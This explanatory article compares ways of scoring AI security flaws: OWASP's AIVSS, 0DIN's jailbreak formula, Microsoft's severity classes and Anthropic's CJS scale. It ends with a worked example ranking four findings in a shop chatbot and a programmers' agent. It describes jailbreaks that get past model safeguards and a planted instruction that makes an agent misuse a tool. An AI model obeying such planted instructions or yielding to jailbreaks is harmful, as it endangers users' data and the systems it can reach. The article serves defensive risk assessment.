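Most of the ten ratings describe the agent rather than the flaw, so a powerful agent pushes every score towards 10. Another of OWASP's examples has F = 9. With the same T and M, a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 would get an AIVSS score of 9.0, and a severe one with a CVSS score of 9.0 would get 9.9. Both are "critical", and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal. AIVSS is probably more useful for deciding which agents to restrict than for ranking the flaws in one of them. OWASP similarly recommends limiting the agent before patching the flaw when the CVSS score is low and the AIVSS score is high.

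Mozilla's 0DIN team scores the jailbreak technique instead. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses the formula

JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3Q)

where V and M are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique works on, R is the share of subjects it works for, and Q is the average quality of the forbidden output. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95.

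This suits a bug bounty, which has to decide what a new technique is worth. 0DIN pays for a submission if any model in scope reaches 70% on one of its tests, or 80% for copying copyrighted text. Results that come only from three developers' models don't qualify, because those models comply too readily. JEF suits the owner of a single application less well. If there are five vendors, a technique that produces perfect instructions for something terrible scores 3.65 when it works on only one of ten models and for one subject. The formula also has no term for how dangerous the subject is, so a perfect copy of a page of *Harry Potter* counts as much as perfect instructions for a nerve agent.

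Microsoft rates severity in words rather than numbers. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced classes that depend mainly on what the attacker can achieve. Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it steals another user's data, or acts with their privileges, without that user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the text of a reply, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it under a separate process. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

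These classes would rank the wrong refund as much more severe than the test string. They don't include a failure rate, though Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a draft scale in mid-2026 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

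Because severity is judged against what existing tools can do, the same reply can become less severe over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before anyone knew about it, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Anthropic runs a bounty programme for such jailbreaks and, like Microsoft, isn't interested in leaked system prompts, which it already publishes.

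### The case for and against a common scale

Events in June 2026 are a strong argument for a common severity scale. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had to suspend access worldwide. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the same things. An agreed measure of what a jailbreak adds might have settled the matter before the government imposed the controls, though Anthropic has an interest in that reading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for a standing government process to assess jailbreak severity and decide how to respond.

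One objection is that companies shouldn't write the scale used to score their own models. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, but its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so this suggestion isn't neutral either. CVSS is also a discouraging precedent, because users were supposed to adjust the base score to their own circumstances and most never did.

The more basic problem is that the four scales measure different things. A bounty programme needs to know how new and general a technique is, a government needs to know what it adds to an attacker's abilities, and a shop needs to know what it could lose. A single number can't convey all three. It would help more if every report gave the same basic facts, so that readers could work out their own rankings: who can trigger the failure, how often it happens, what the system can reach and who gets hurt.

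### Four findings in two systems

Suppose testers report four findings in a shop's public chatbot, and the same four in an agent that the shop's 20 programmers use. The failure rates are the same in both:

- **Server crash.** A malformed request always stops the server, which restarts itself after two minutes.
- **Glitch token.** The model misreads one particular name in 90% of the requests that contain it.
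- **Unsafe tool call.** A planted instruction makes the model misuse a tool in 0.5% of attempts.
- **Data leakage.** One reply in 10,000 contains part of somebody else's conversation.

A simple way to rank findings is to multiply the number of opportunities for failure per month by the failure rate and the cost of each failure. The figures here are invented. In the shop, conversations contain customers' addresses, the tool can refund up to $60, and the gateway limits attackers to 1,000 attempts a month. The programmers' agent is on a private network, and all its users can already read the same code. Its tool can change the live shop, and it reads ten web pages a month that contain planted instructions.

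| Finding | CVSS 3.1 | Shop chatbot, per month | Programmers' agent, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server crash | 7.5 | 20 × 100% × $20 = $400 | 1 × 100% × $40 = $40 |
| Glitch token | 0.0 | 200 × 90% × $1 = $180 | 500 × 90% × $2 = $900 |
| Unsafe tool call | 5.9 | 1,000 × 0.5% × $60 = $300 | 10 × 0.5% × $50,000 = $2,500 |
| Data leakage | 5.9 | 100,000 × 0.01% × $500 = $5,000 | 10,000 × 0.01% × $10 = $10 |

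The CVSS scores assume that the attacker needs no account, that the last two findings are hard to trigger, and that each of the three security findings seriously harms either confidentiality, integrity or availability.

For the shop, the leak is the most severe finding, followed by the crash, the tool call and the glitch token. For the programmers, the order is tool call, glitch token, crash, leak. The leak comes last for them because there is hardly anything to leak between colleagues. In both systems, ranking by failure rate would put the crash first and the leak last, and CVSS would also put the crash first.

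The numbers of attempts are the least reliable figures, because an attacker chooses them. If the gateway's limit failed and someone made 20,000 attempts at a refund, the expected loss would be $6,000, more than the expected loss from the leak. An attacker who crashed the server every time it restarted could do so about 21,600 times in a month and cost the shop over $400,000. The crash may also be the easiest of the four findings to fix, if a newer version of the engine already contains the repair. In that case, it makes sense to install the new version first, even though the leak ranks higher.

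Averages can also make a rare disaster look manageable. The programmers' $2,500 a month comes from a 5% chance each month of losing $50,000. If the company couldn't absorb that loss, it should remove the agent's access to the live shop immediately, whatever the other findings cost.
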